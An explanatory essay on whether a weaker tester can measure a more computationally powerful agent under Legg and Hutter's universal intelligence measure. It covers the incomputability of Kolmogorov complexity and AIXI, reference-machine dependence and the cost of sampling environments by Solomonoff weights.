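# Can an intelligence test be run by an agent with less computing power than the agent being measured?

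## What does it mean for a tester to have less computing power than the agent it tests?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical definition of intelligence, meant to put machines, animals and people on one scale. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) turned an informal definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", into a formula. The formula scores an agent by its expected success across every task that a computer could in principle run, giving the most weight to simple tasks. Modern IQ scores compare a person with other people. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute score because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology.

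*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the definition as the formal background for the terms "human-level" AI and "superintelligence", but does not apply it literally. Applying it literally would require a tester, meaning a person, program or institution that sets tasks, runs them and marks the results. Testers of current AI systems can no longer assume that they are as capable as the agent they test. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) discusses how to examine machines that may become more capable than the people who write the tests, and uses a language model with 14 billion parameters to grade the difficulty of questions for far stronger commercial models. Whether a weaker tester can measure a stronger agent in general depends on exactly what the tester has to compute, which depends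 on the details of the definition.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter took their set-up from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action from a finite list. The agent gets no instructions in words, since a tester cannot assume that every machine or animal understands language, so it has to work out the task from the rewards. Legg and Hutter concede that a low score may therefore mean that the agent could not do the task, or only that it never found out what the task was.

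One of their examples is a guessing game. Someone tosses two coins, and the agent guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time and each of the other guesses a quarter of the time, so an agent that always says "one" expects 50 cents a round. If the coins are bent so that each shows heads 80 percent of the time, "two" is right in 64 percent of rounds. An agent that keeps count will eventually switch to "two", while an agent that always says "one" will keep earning less. The rules, the odds and the payments all belong to the environment, as does the opponent in a two-player game. The simplest environment is a sequence to be predicted, where the agent's guesses earn rewards but don't affect what comes next.

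An agent's success in an environment is its expected total reward, written V. Legg and Hutter considered discounting later rewards at a fixed rate, the usual way to keep the total finite, but any such rate limits how far ahead planning is useful. If each reward counts 95 percent as much as the one before, the planning horizon is about 20 turns. They instead allowed only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, so V lies between 0 and 1 for every agent in every environment.

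### Simplicity and the reference machine

There are infinitely many environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Legg and Hutter instead give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. IQ test examiners implicitly apply the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, but its next value is 58. The examiner marks 10 as correct because "add two" is the simpler rule.

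Measuring simplicity requires a fixed computer, here a universal Turing machine called the reference machine. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, and a universal one can imitate any other when given the right program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K for short, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of coin flips almost certainly has a K close to its own length. No program can compute K for every object, so in practice testers estimate it.

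An environment also has a K if some program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter allow only these computable environments. The coin game is one of them because a short program can calculate the odds of each toss, even though no program can predict the result.

The weights go back to a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff worked out around 1960. If the reference machine is fed a program made of coin flips, any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ. An environment's Solomonoff weight is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that produce it. Legg and Hutter count only the shortest program, which gives a weight of 2⁻ᴷ and agrees with the full sum up to a constant factor. To keep the weights from adding up to more than 1, the machine must be able to tell where a program ends, so no valid program can be the beginning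 of another.

### The score Υ

With these pieces the universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ stands for an environment and the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward stays within 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. The factor in front of it is the environment's weight. For each environment, then, one multiplies how well the agent does by how simple the environment is, and adds up the results.

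In a toy version with two environments, the 3-bit one has a weight of 1/8 and the 5-bit one has a weight of 1/32. Agent A is good at the simple environment and agent B at the complex one.

| | Weight | V of agent A | V of agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-bit environment | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 5-bit environment | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Weighted sum | | 0.116 | 0.041 |

A perfect agent would score 0.156. Agents A and B mirror each other, yet A scores almost three times as high as B. A specialist does badly on the real sum for the same reason. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a high reward in one rather complex environment and almost none elsewhere, so Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which action earned a reward after which observation.

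The preference for simplicity gives any single environment of more than 100 bits a weight of less than 2⁻¹⁰⁰. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of 100 bits or less decide an agent's score almost completely. That conclusion is probably too hasty, because the number of environments grows with their length almost as fast as the weight of each one shrinks. The combined weight of the long environments therefore depends on the reference machine.

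The choice of reference machine also affects the scores. On a different machine, the two toy environments might take 5 and 3 bits, and agent B would lead by the same margin. If one machine can run another's programs through an interpreter, switching to it from the other raises K by at most the interpreter's length. But a shift of only ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that a tester can pick any one environment and find a reference machine on which an agent's performance there determines its score to within an arbitrarily small error. Legg and Hutter admit that they have no elegant solution, but they expect that switching between two simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. A tester who wants others to trust the score should name the machine before seeing the results.

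### Why computing power is a different quantity

Υ depends on what an agent does, not on how it chooses its actions. Two agents that act identically therefore have the same Υ, even if one needs infinitely more computation to choose each action. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011) point this out in *Measuring Intelligence through Games* and count it as a limitation, since the slower agent would never act.

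Legg and Hutter deliberately left computation out of their definition of intelligence, although other researchers had included limited resources in theirs. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They apply the same reasoning to an agent that works from a huge table of stored answers. If it succeeds across a wide range of environments, it has a high Υ, however inefficient the table is. Efficiency matters to them, but they treat it as a second quantity, the amount of intelligence per unit of computation. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar division. It uses their score as its example and treats energy use separately, but notes that a physical system's intelligence depends on its hardware as well as its algorithm.

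An agent's intelligence, as measured by Υ, is distinct from its computing power. The highest possible Υ belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, weights them by simplicity and picks the action with the best expected outcome. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) observes that this ideal takes no account of the agent's own computation. In fact, no computer can run AIXI. A supercomputer that acts at random has a very low Υ, while the table-keeping program that outranks Deep Blue would run on any home computer. So knowing whether the tester or the agent has more computing power is not enough to tell which is more intelligent. In practice, the two quantities often go together, because a program that can search further tends to act better, but an argument about one does not automatically apply to the other.

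Schaul and colleagues propose to account for computation by giving every agent the same time budget and scoring the rewards it earns within that time. They reject the more obvious approach of adjusting an agent's reward for the time it uses, because an agent that acts very fast and at random could then score well despite poor results. A time budget makes computing power part of what the test measures, which it is not under plain Υ.

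### Three jobs and four kinds of computing power

Legg and Hutter sketch how a practical test might work. The tester would have three jobs: generate random programs that describe environments, let the agent act in each one, and add up the results, weighting each by the length of its program.

Setting the tasks means choosing the environments, and running them means computing the agent's next observation and reward after each action. The amount of computation this takes has little to do with the length of the environment's program, since a few lines of code can take years to run. Schaul and colleagues therefore propose a measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length, as in Levin complexity, a computable relative of Kolmogorov complexity (K).

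Marking usually takes computing power, even though the environment gives out the rewards and the tester only has to add them up. If the task is to answer a question, the environment can reward a correct answer only if it contains the answer or some way of checking it. A total reward of 0.4 is also hard to interpret by itself, because it could be the best that any agent could achieve or a poor result where 1 was possible. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing gets full marks. Υ itself requires no comparison with the best possible score, but a tester who wants to say that an agent did well, or that a task was hard, needs an answer key, which is either the right answer or the best possible score.

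In chess, running the environment can take far more computing power than the tester's other jobs. The rules fit into a short program, and a beginner can recognize checkmate. But the environment includes the opponent, and to find out how good a very strong player is, the tester needs an opponent strong enough to challenge it.

"Computing power" also covers several things, and a tester can be short of one and rich in another:

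- program length, the number of bits in the tester's own instructions;
- time per step, the number of operations between one action and the next observation;
- memory, the amount of data the tester can hold;
- number of trials, meaning how many environments the tester can run and how often it can repeat each.

Suppose a tester examines an agent on chess endgames. The tester can perform only a thousand operations per move, while the agent can perform a billion. But the tester has a terabyte of storage, and the agent has only a gigabyte of memory. The tester stores a table of the best move in every position with up to a certain number of pieces, so it can mark each of the agent's moves correctly by looking it up. During the exam, the tester is weaker than the agent in operations per move but not in memory. However, someone had to compute the table beforehand, which probably took a great deal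 of computation. Anyone who claims that a weak tester can do the job has to say whether that computation counts as part of the tester's computing power.

A shortage of time per step causes the least trouble, at least when agent and environment take turns. A slow tester can make a fast agent wait, though the test then takes longer and the agent may use the wait to think. Schaul and colleagues prefer environments that keep running while the agent thinks, so that slow agents score worse, but a slow tester cannot run such an environment fast enough.

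Extra trials have a drawback, because the agent may learn from them. Legg and Hutter mention that a tester could go through the environments in order, starting with the shortest program, but would have to reset the agent's memory each time. Otherwise the agent could learn the order and exploit it.

### Does it take intelligence to measure intelligence?

In Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, a judge converses by teletype with a machine and a human, and the machine passes if judges cannot tell which is which. The result depends on who the judges are. Legg and Hutter recall a contest in which a judge took a human for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". The judge marked the candidate wrongly because the judge could only mark against a personal idea of what people know, and the candidate knew more than that.

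In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) ask whether we need intelligence to detect and measure intelligence in others. They call Turing's game an "intelligent intelligence test", because it takes two intelligent parties to evaluate a third. They grant that a more intelligent evaluator may well run a more effective test, since it could discover better procedures along the way. But they worry about reliability, because an intelligent evaluator may follow no clear procedure and may not be fair. They would rather have a test that adapts closely to the agent by a fixed and standard method. This would help weak testers, because a modest program can carry out a fixed method.

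Dowe and Hernández-Orallo's method is a loop. The tester picks a task, a speed and resolution for the signals, and a duration, then runs the task, records the score and uses the record to choose the next round. A low score may only mean that the signals were too fast or too fine-grained for this agent, so the tester searches for the conditions under which the agent does best and reports that best score. The reported score will tend to be too low, because the tester can try only some of the possible conditions in any finite time. On their account, the less the tester knows, the more trials it needs. In the mildest case it lacks only the right speed and resolution. In harder cases it does not know which channel the agent can perceive, or what the agent finds rewarding. In the extreme case, which they compare to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, it does not even know which part of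 its surroundings is the agent. But a very long search may train the agent and make it more intelligent than it was at the start, and the score will then be too high.

The preprint *Efficient Test of General Intelligence Requires Cognitive Proximity of Agents* (2025) gives a more pessimistic answer. It argues that an assessor can rank a learner both accurately and efficiently only if the two are cognitively close. The argument applies only to assessors that try to avoid sampling the learner's environment and responses afresh. The difficulty is therefore the amount of computation that sampling takes, which is still a serious problem for a tester with little computing power.

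*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) turns the imitation game into a comparison between any two agents. Agent A counts as at least as intelligent as agent B if B, in conversation, can hardly do better than chance at telling A from another copy of B. B is the judge and may be much weaker than A, so a weak tester can apparently certify that a stronger agent is at least as intelligent as the tester. B alone cannot certify that A is strictly more intelligent, because Mitropolsky requires a second experiment for that, in which A is the judge and B tries to pass for A. Mitropolsky sets aside how much computation either agent uses, so the proposal applies more directly to testers with less intelligence than to testers with less computing power.

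To show that a tester can measure an agent with more computing power, one must show that it can set the test, run it, mark the results and reach a verdict. To set the test, it must use a short program and little time to generate environments in roughly the proportions given by Solomonoff's prior, and some of these must be hard for the agent even though the tester made them. To run the test, it must compute every observation, reward and opponent's move within its own limits of time and memory. To mark the results, it must recognise a good result that it could not have produced. It may have an answer key from the start, or it may receive a certificate, which is extra information that lets a weak checker confirm an answer. It must then reach a verdict within the number of trials it has the resources to run, and before the agent has learned the test.

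## Which parts of a universal intelligence score can no tester compute or prove?

Even a tester with unlimited time and memory cannot compute some of the quantities in the definition of Υ, such as the exact weight of every environment. Other quantities can be computed with enough time and memory. For example, a powerful tester can often calculate the best possible score in a single known environment, while a weak tester lacks the resources to do so.

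### Why no program can compute K

Υ weights each environment by 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a tester needs K to compute the exact score. Running every program, shortest first, until one produces the environment doesn't reliably find K, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can tell which ones (the halting problem is undecidable). A shorter program that is still running may yet produce the environment, and the tester can't always rule it out.

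A cleverer method would fail too, because no program can compute K for every string. Suppose a million-bit program could. A search program could then use it to compute K for each string in order of length, and print the first string whose K exceeds two million. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs of two million bits or less. The search program consists of the million-bit program, the number two million and a short loop, so it is barely longer than a million bits. Yet it prints a string that no program of two million bits or less can print, which is a contradiction. A high enough threshold produces the same contradiction for a longer K-program, so no such program can exist.

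This argument doesn't depend on the programs' speed or memory use, so it applies to every tester. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) gives a stronger version, in which a program that never reports a wrong complexity can give answers for only finitely many strings. Even with the full string, a tester would need about 20 more bits of information to know the complexity of some million-bit strings, roughly as many as it takes to write that complexity down.

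### Estimates that can only come down

A tester can still approach K from above. A string's K is never much more than the string's length, because a program can contain the string and print it. The tester runs every program up to that length for a thousand steps, notes the shortest one that has printed the string, then allows two thousand steps, and so on. The estimate never rises, and after some finite number of steps it equals K. But *Kolmogorov complexity in perspective* (2008) points out that we cannot bound that number of steps. The tester may already have the right value without knowing it, and any general way of recognising the right value would turn the procedure into a program that computes K.

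The estimate also has no known margin of error. Vitányi shows that for any step limit and any margin the tester chooses, the estimate will be too high by more than that margin for infinitely many strings. No procedure approaches K from below, so the tester cannot narrow the value down between an upper and a lower bound.

An ordinary file compressor finds no pattern in the first million binary digits of π, so a tester who relies on one will estimate their Kolmogorov complexity, K, at about a million bits, although a program of at most a few thousand bits can calculate them. Vitányi accepts compressors as a guide to the complexity of natural data, on the assumption that such data contain no hidden constructions like π. A tester who makes puzzles out of programs cannot assume that. The tester could restrict the puzzles to a known class of models. Some such classes have a computable estimate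 of K whose chance of being wrong by more than k bits falls exponentially with k, but the test would then no longer cover all computable environments.

Vitányi describes a fast algorithm that turns any string into a fairly short list of programs, at least one of which is guaranteed to print the string and to be within a fixed number of bits of the shortest program that does. The tester can't identify that program, because it would have to run the candidates, and some of them may never halt.

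The errors carry over to Υ and can reverse a ranking. In the toy version with two environments, agent A was good at the 3-bit environment and agent B at the 5-bit one, and A won by 0.116 to 0.041. If the tester has found only a 6-bit program for the simpler environment, that environment's weight is 1/64 instead of 1/8, and B wins by 0.030 to 0.017 until somebody finds the 3-bit program.

Estimates of K are never too low, so estimates of the weights are never too high, and the total over the environments that the tester has run is a lower bound on Υ. The weights sum to at most 1, so the tester can get an upper bound by assuming that the agent would get full marks on all the weight not yet accounted for. In the toy example, the tester has accounted for less than 5 percent of the weight, so it knows only that A's true score lies between 0.017 and 0.970. Further searching narrows this interval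 but never reduces it to a single value, because part of the maximum total of 1 goes to programs that never work and to longer programs for the same environments, and no program can compute how large that part is.

A tester who draws random programs does not need to compute K, because each environment then appears about as often as its weight requires. Legg and Veness (2011) use this method in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but they still face the halting problem when they run the programs. They therefore discard any program that exceeds a limit on computing steps, which changes the weights by an unknown amount.

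### Chaitin's theorem and the answer key

Since K is not computable in general, the tester might try to prove only that a particular string is complex. Picking a complex string is easy. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the standard counting argument, which is that there are too few short programs for most strings to have one, so at least a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᶜ of all n-bit strings have a K of n − c or more. Someone who records 1,000 coin tosses can be 99.9 percent sure that the resulting string has a K of at least 990.

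But it is usually impossible to prove this about the string in question. In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin studied formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. He showed that for any formal system that proves only true statements about K, there is a constant L such that the system cannot prove "K(x) is greater than L" for any string x, even though this is true of all but finitely many strings.

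The proof resembles the one for the K-program. A program could list every proof in the system, stop at the first one that shows K(x) to be greater than L for some x, and print that x. If the axioms and the search routine take up 10,000 bits and L is 20,000, which takes 15 bits to write, the program is 10,015 bits long. If its search ever succeeded, it would print a string that no program of 20,000 bits or less can print. The search therefore never succeeds, so the system contains no such proof. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) states that a true theory cannot prove that a string has a complexity greater than the theory's own, up to a constant. A faster computer finds proofs sooner but does not change L. New axioms can raise L, but only by roughly the number of bits they add.

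This affects any test in which the correct answer is the simplest one, as in sequence puzzles. The tester knows the rule used to write the puzzle, but can rarely prove that no shorter rule fits the terms shown, unless the rule is very short. An agent may find a shorter rule that fits those terms but continues the sequence differently. The agent is then right by the tester's own convention, but the tester marks it wrong because its answer doesn't match the key. Under Υ, the environment gives rewards according to its own program, whether or not that program is the shortest, so missing a shorter program would only make the tester give the environment the wrong weight.

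How often a tester makes this mistake does depend on computing power. A tester as powerful as the agent could search for shorter rules before setting the puzzle, and would probably catch most of those the agent could find. A weaker tester would miss more. Neither tester could prove that no shorter rule remained. Legg has proved a related limit, that the power of prediction algorithms cannot be proved past a certain level of complexity.

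### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy ranks uncomputable quantities by how far they are from being computable. Checking whether a program halts takes one search, which may never end. Checking whether it halts on every input takes a search like that for each of infinitely many inputs, so this problem is one level higher. Each further layer of nesting adds another level.

For numbers, the lowest level consists of the computable ones, which a program can work out to any precision and then stop. The next level consists of numbers that a program can approach from one side, as with K. The third consists of the limit-computable numbers, for which a program's guesses may go up and down before they settle on the right value, and nothing indicates when they have settled. Such a program is an "anytime algorithm", because one can stop it at any time and take its latest guess. Beyond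 that level, no ordinary program's guesses settle on the right value in every case, so one would need an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about whether programs halt.

In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) locate Solomonoff's prior in this hierarchy. The prior gives the probability that a random program will print something beginning with a given string. A program can approximate this probability from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2⁻ⁿ whenever an n-bit program has finished printing the string. Predicting what comes next requires the conditional form, the probability of a continuation given the symbols so far, which is one prior probability divided by another. Both estimates keep rising, so their ratio can move either way, and the conditional form is only limit computable. Leike and Hutter also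 consider a variant that excludes programs with finite output. On some reference machines, this variant is not even limit computable.

Solomonoff's prior cannot be computable. If it were, a program could use it to generate a sequence by always choosing the next symbol with the lower probability under the prior. The prior probability of the sequence would then at least halve with every symbol. But this contradicts the definition of Solomonoff's prior, under which the probability of any sequence generated by a program stays above some fixed positive number, however long the sequence gets.

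A similar argument applies to AIXI, the agent with the highest possible Υ. Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI is not computable for any reference machine. If it were, an environment could simulate AIXI and give no reward until the agent did something AIXI would not do. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own policy. Because it gives this environment positive weight, it would expect more reward from deviating, so its policy could not be optimal.

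With an unlimited future, AIXI as originally defined is not limit computable either, at least on some reference machines. One reason is that two actions may have equal value, and establishing that two values are exactly equal is harder than finding the larger one when they differ. The other is that the original definition counts only rewards from histories that go on forever. Leike and Hutter remove both problems by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin of the best and by counting rewards earned before an environment ends. The resulting agent is limit computable.

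| What the tester wants | The most that any program can do |
|---|---|
| K of a string | Approach it from above |
| Solomonoff's prior | Approach it from below |
| Solomonoff's conditional probability | Make guesses that eventually settle |
| AIXI's exact action, original definition | On some reference machines, not even that |
| An action nearly as good as the best, revised definition | Make guesses that eventually settle |
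| A nearly optimal action in one known environment, with discounting | Compute it |

In the last row, the environment never ends, the tester can compute its probabilities, and later rewards count for less at a known rate. The tester can then ignore everything beyond some horizon and compare all the possible plans up to it. In principle, this gives the tester an answer key for a single environment of this kind, but producing it can take too much computation. With ten possible actions and a horizon of 20 turns, there are 10²⁰ sequences of actions to compare, even before allowing for chance. Legg and Hutter's own version of Υ has no discounting and hence no known horizon, so a tester can in general only approach the best score from below.

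### How the reference machine can decide the result

Even a tester with access to an oracle would have to choose a reference machine, and on some machines a single environment determines almost the entire score. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2009) shows how to build such a machine from any universal machine and any chosen environment. On the new machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment, and every other program must begin with 21 zeros. The new machine is still universal, but the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the other environments together have a weight of less than a millionth. An agent's Υ is therefore within a millionth of half its score in the chosen environment.

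Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which one first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, and the other leads to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. (They scale the rewards so that the total stays within 1.) They give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight and leave the rest to the usual mixture. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. A tester who knows what an agent will do first can make that action lead to hell. This also works against AIXI if it was built for a different machine.

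*Bad Universal Priors* also describes a "dogmatic" prior, which gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves like the usual mixture as long as the agent follows one chosen policy, and gives no reward once it deviates. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores very close to the highest possible score under some prior of this kind. The paper's third construction is for agents with a fixed lifetime. Each program begins with random bits that scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment, so the agent's choices have no effect and all agents score the same.

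"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" concludes that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". Using a smaller set of environments does not solve the problem, because anyone free to choose the weights can rig any mixture of interactive environments. Plain prediction is more robust, because a wrong guess does not affect what comes next, whereas a wrong action can shut the agent out of every later reward. With Solomonoff's prior, a change of machine adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of wrong predictions in a computable sequence. But that guarantee applies to the ideal predictor, and a tester who scores other predictors still has to decide how much each sequence should count.

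### Choosing a natural machine, or a human scale

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and the usual reply is to require a simple, natural one. Kolmogorov expected reasonable machines to agree, for practical purposes, on the complexity of the text of *War and Peace*. That is plausible because the text runs to millions of bits, so a difference of a hundred hardly matters. But in Υ, a difference of a hundred bits in an environment's complexity changes its weight by a factor of about 10³⁰.

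Nobody has found a neutral definition of a "natural" machine. One proposal is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters. Leike and Hutter object that somebody still has to choose the standard machine. The limit on interpreter length would also have to be very tight, because a machine can give 99.9 percent of the weight to a rigged environment by adding only ten bits to every ordinary program. Markus Müller tried to do without a standard machine by looking for a stable probability distribution over all universal machines, based on how easily they imitate one another, but no such distribution exists.

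Legg and Veness expect the choice of machine to matter, but not so much that a useful test becomes impossible. A machine like the programming language Lisp would favour environments built from lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. They considered a complex machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, which would bring the test closer to the real world but be much harder to build. They chose BF, a language with eight instructions, for their experiment. They also argue that very powerful agents will do well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments first. Practice would solve the heaven-and-hell problem, since the agent would soon learn which first action to avoid. But it is less help to the limited agents that testers actually have.

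*Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes using an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, because numbers describe much of the physical world. Weighting all environments equally is not a workable alternative. The paper proves that, for environments with finitely many states that never return to an earlier state, equal weights for all environments of the same size give every agent the same score. Past behaviour then provides no information about the future, so there is nothing to learn. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* proposes replacing numerical scores with a comparison of two agents at a time, treating environments as voters on which agent is better. This requires a rule for deciding which infinite groups of environments form a majority. Mathematicians have shown that suitable rules exist but that nobody can write one down.

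*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argues against a universal scale. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who are good at one sport tend to be good at others, so we can speak of general fitness, but no human body is fit for the surface of Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest one. On this view, a measure of intelligence has to specify the range of tasks it covers, and at present we can only meaningfully assess tasks relevant to humans. Chollet therefore considers a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary.

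This is probably the better choice for a tester who wants to know how useful a system will be to people. It replaces an arbitrary machine with a range of tasks that people can discuss and criticise. But it gives up the scale that Legg and Hutter wanted for comparing very different kinds of agent. A tester limited to tasks that people understand may also have trouble ranking two agents that can both do all of them. It doesn't get rid of K either, because Chollet's formal definition of intelligence is also based on algorithmic information theory.

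## How much computation does it take to sample environments by Solomonoff's weights?

After choosing a reference machine, a tester can estimate an agent's score by drawing environments at random, roughly in proportion to their weights, and averaging the agent's results. The tester does not need to know any environment's complexity. The computation required depends on how long the environments take to run and how many the tester has to draw.

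### Drawing environments with coin flips

The procedure, which Legg and Veness turned into a working test, has four steps:

1. Start the reference machine, and toss a coin whenever it asks for the next bit of its program.
2. Stop tossing when the program is complete.
3. Let the agent act in the environment that the program describes, and record the total reward on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat this N times and take the plain average of the rewards.

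The average is unweighted because the coin flips already produce each program in proportion to its weight. Any particular 10-bit program comes up on average once in 1,024 draws, and any particular 11-bit program half as often. Step 2 relies on the rule that no valid program is the beginning of another.

Calculating the weight of one given environment is much harder. The tester would need its shortest program, or all of its programs for the full Solomonoff weight. The tester couldn't collect these programs by looking for repeated environments in the sample, because that requires deciding whether two programs describe the same environment. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide this or any other non-trivial question about what a program computes from its text. The tester doesn't need to know which programs are equivalent in order to sample. If a thousand different programs describe one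 environment, each comes up at its own rate, and those rates add up in the average.

The result estimates a variant of Υ that gives more weight to environments with many programs. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of a string with three shortest programs and four that are one bit longer. Together, these seven programs make the string five times as likely as one of the shortest programs would alone. The coding theorem guarantees that this factor never exceeds a fixed constant, however complex the string is.

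A constant factor can still change a ranking. In the toy version with two environments, agent A won by 0.116 to 0.041 because it was good at the 3-bit environment. If the 5-bit environment had five times as much weight, agent B would win by 0.153 to 0.128. Neither set of weights is better justified, but a tester should not mix scores from the two.

### How long to wait for a program

Some of the programs drawn will never respond, and no procedure can identify all of them in advance. So the tester has to stop waiting at some point, and would like to know how much it loses by stopping.

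The simplest case is a program that only has to stop once. The probability that a random program ever stops is Chaitin's constant, Ω. Let T(n) be the number of steps a tester must wait until the programs that have stopped account for all of Ω except a remainder smaller than 2⁻ⁿ. By then, every program of up to n bits that will ever stop has done so, because one that stopped later would add at least 2⁻ⁿ to the total, which is more than remains. So a tester who could compute T(n), or any upper limit on it, could solve the halting problem.

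T(n) eventually outgrows every computable function. Suppose some computable function f gave a long enough wait for n = 1,000,000. A program could then run all programs for f(n) steps and add up the probabilities of those that stopped to get about a million bits of Ω. It would need to contain only f and the number n, which takes about 40 bits to write in a form that marks its own end. But Chaitin explains that it takes an N-bit program to calculate N bits of Ω (*Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics*, 2004). This holds up to a constant, so f can give a long enough wait for small n but must fail for all sufficiently large n.

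*Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen, 2015) uses the busy beaver function to describe how long it takes for all but a given fraction of halting programs to halt. This function gives the longest time a halting program of a given length can run, and it too grows faster than every computable function.

The wait can still be short for modest accuracy on a particular machine. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* (2002), Calude, Dinneen and Shu ran every program of up to 84 bits on one universal machine for up to 100 instructions, and proved that those still running would never stop. This gave them the first 64 bits of that machine's Ω. A tester that used the same machine could therefore give up on a program after 100 instructions and lose almost no accuracy. But it would know this only because of a proof for that machine and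 those program lengths, and no general method extends such proofs to longer programs.

### Do most programs stop quickly?

Calude and Stay prove in *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* that, for any k, one can compute a time limit after which a program that is still running has a probability of less than 2⁻ᵏ of ever stopping. This seems to contradict the result on T(n), and it would if it were a statement about the share of random programs.

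The difference is that Ω is the probability that a random program ever stops, while Calude and Stay pick a running time at random as well as a program. They assume that the times follow a computable probability distribution, which makes very late times rare and lets a program calculate how rare. Their bound on the probability that a program stops late is the probability of picking a late time, so it would be the same even if half of all programs ran for a googol steps and then stopped.

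They defend the assumption with a second result that doesn't depend on it. If an n-bit program stops after t steps, a slightly longer program can run it, count the steps and print t. So t has a complexity of little more than n bits, however large t is. Most large numbers are far more complex, so once an n-bit program has run for about 2²ⁿ steps, the times at which it can still stop are very sparse among all later times.

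That is true, but it concerns the density of stopping times, and a tester needs to know the number of programs. A million programs could all stop at the same step, even if such steps are rare. The threshold is also high. For a 20-bit program it can be 2⁴⁵ steps, or about 35 trillion, and Calude and Stay call the computation hopeless for programs of more than 100 bits. They add that the choice of distribution is "paramount" and that one can rig the machine to make programs run for an absurdly long or short time.

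Even without deliberate rigging, the machine's design matters a great deal. Bienvenu and colleagues recall a result that an approximate halting test succeeds for almost all Turing machines whose tape has an end on one side, but mostly because these machines soon run off that end. Legg and Veness made halting more likely by stopping any program that tried to write too much output. About 90 percent of their programs finished within a limit of 1,000 steps per turn.

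### What a time limit leaves out

Suppose a tester discards a tenth of the programs it draws because they exceed the limit. Some would never have responded, so they are not environments and should add nothing to the score. Others would have responded one step later, and the agent could have earned anything from 0 to 1 in those. Its true average could therefore be up to 0.1 higher than the total reward from the remaining programs divided by the total number of draws. More samples would not reduce this uncertainty. If the tester instead divides by the number of programs it kept, as Legg and Veness did, it gets an exact score for a different collection of environments.

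That collection has fewer slow environments. A short program can describe an opponent that searches millions of positions before each move, or a sequence whose next term takes a long calculation. A weak tester has to discard these environments first, although they may be the ones that would separate two strong agents. An environment can stay in the test with a smaller weight if a longer program produces it faster, for example by storing a table of results that the slow program calculates.

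An environment program may respond promptly for 999 turns and get stuck on the next, or get stuck only after certain actions. Whether the tester discards it can therefore depend on what the agent does, so two agents could start with the same list of environments and finish with scores based on different ones. The tester can avoid this by dropping an environment for both agents whenever it fails with either, but the collection then depends on which agents took the test together.

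### Charging for time

Instead of cutting programs off at a fixed limit, a tester can give less weight to slow ones, for example by using Levin complexity, or Kt, in place of K:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p) + log₂(running time of p), over all programs p that produce x.

Doubling a program's running time adds 1 to its score, as does one extra bit of length. A 20-bit program that runs for 2²⁰ steps, about a million, scores 20 + 20 = 40. A 30-bit program that produces the same string in 64 steps scores 30 + 6 = 36, so the longer program has the lower score and is preferred.

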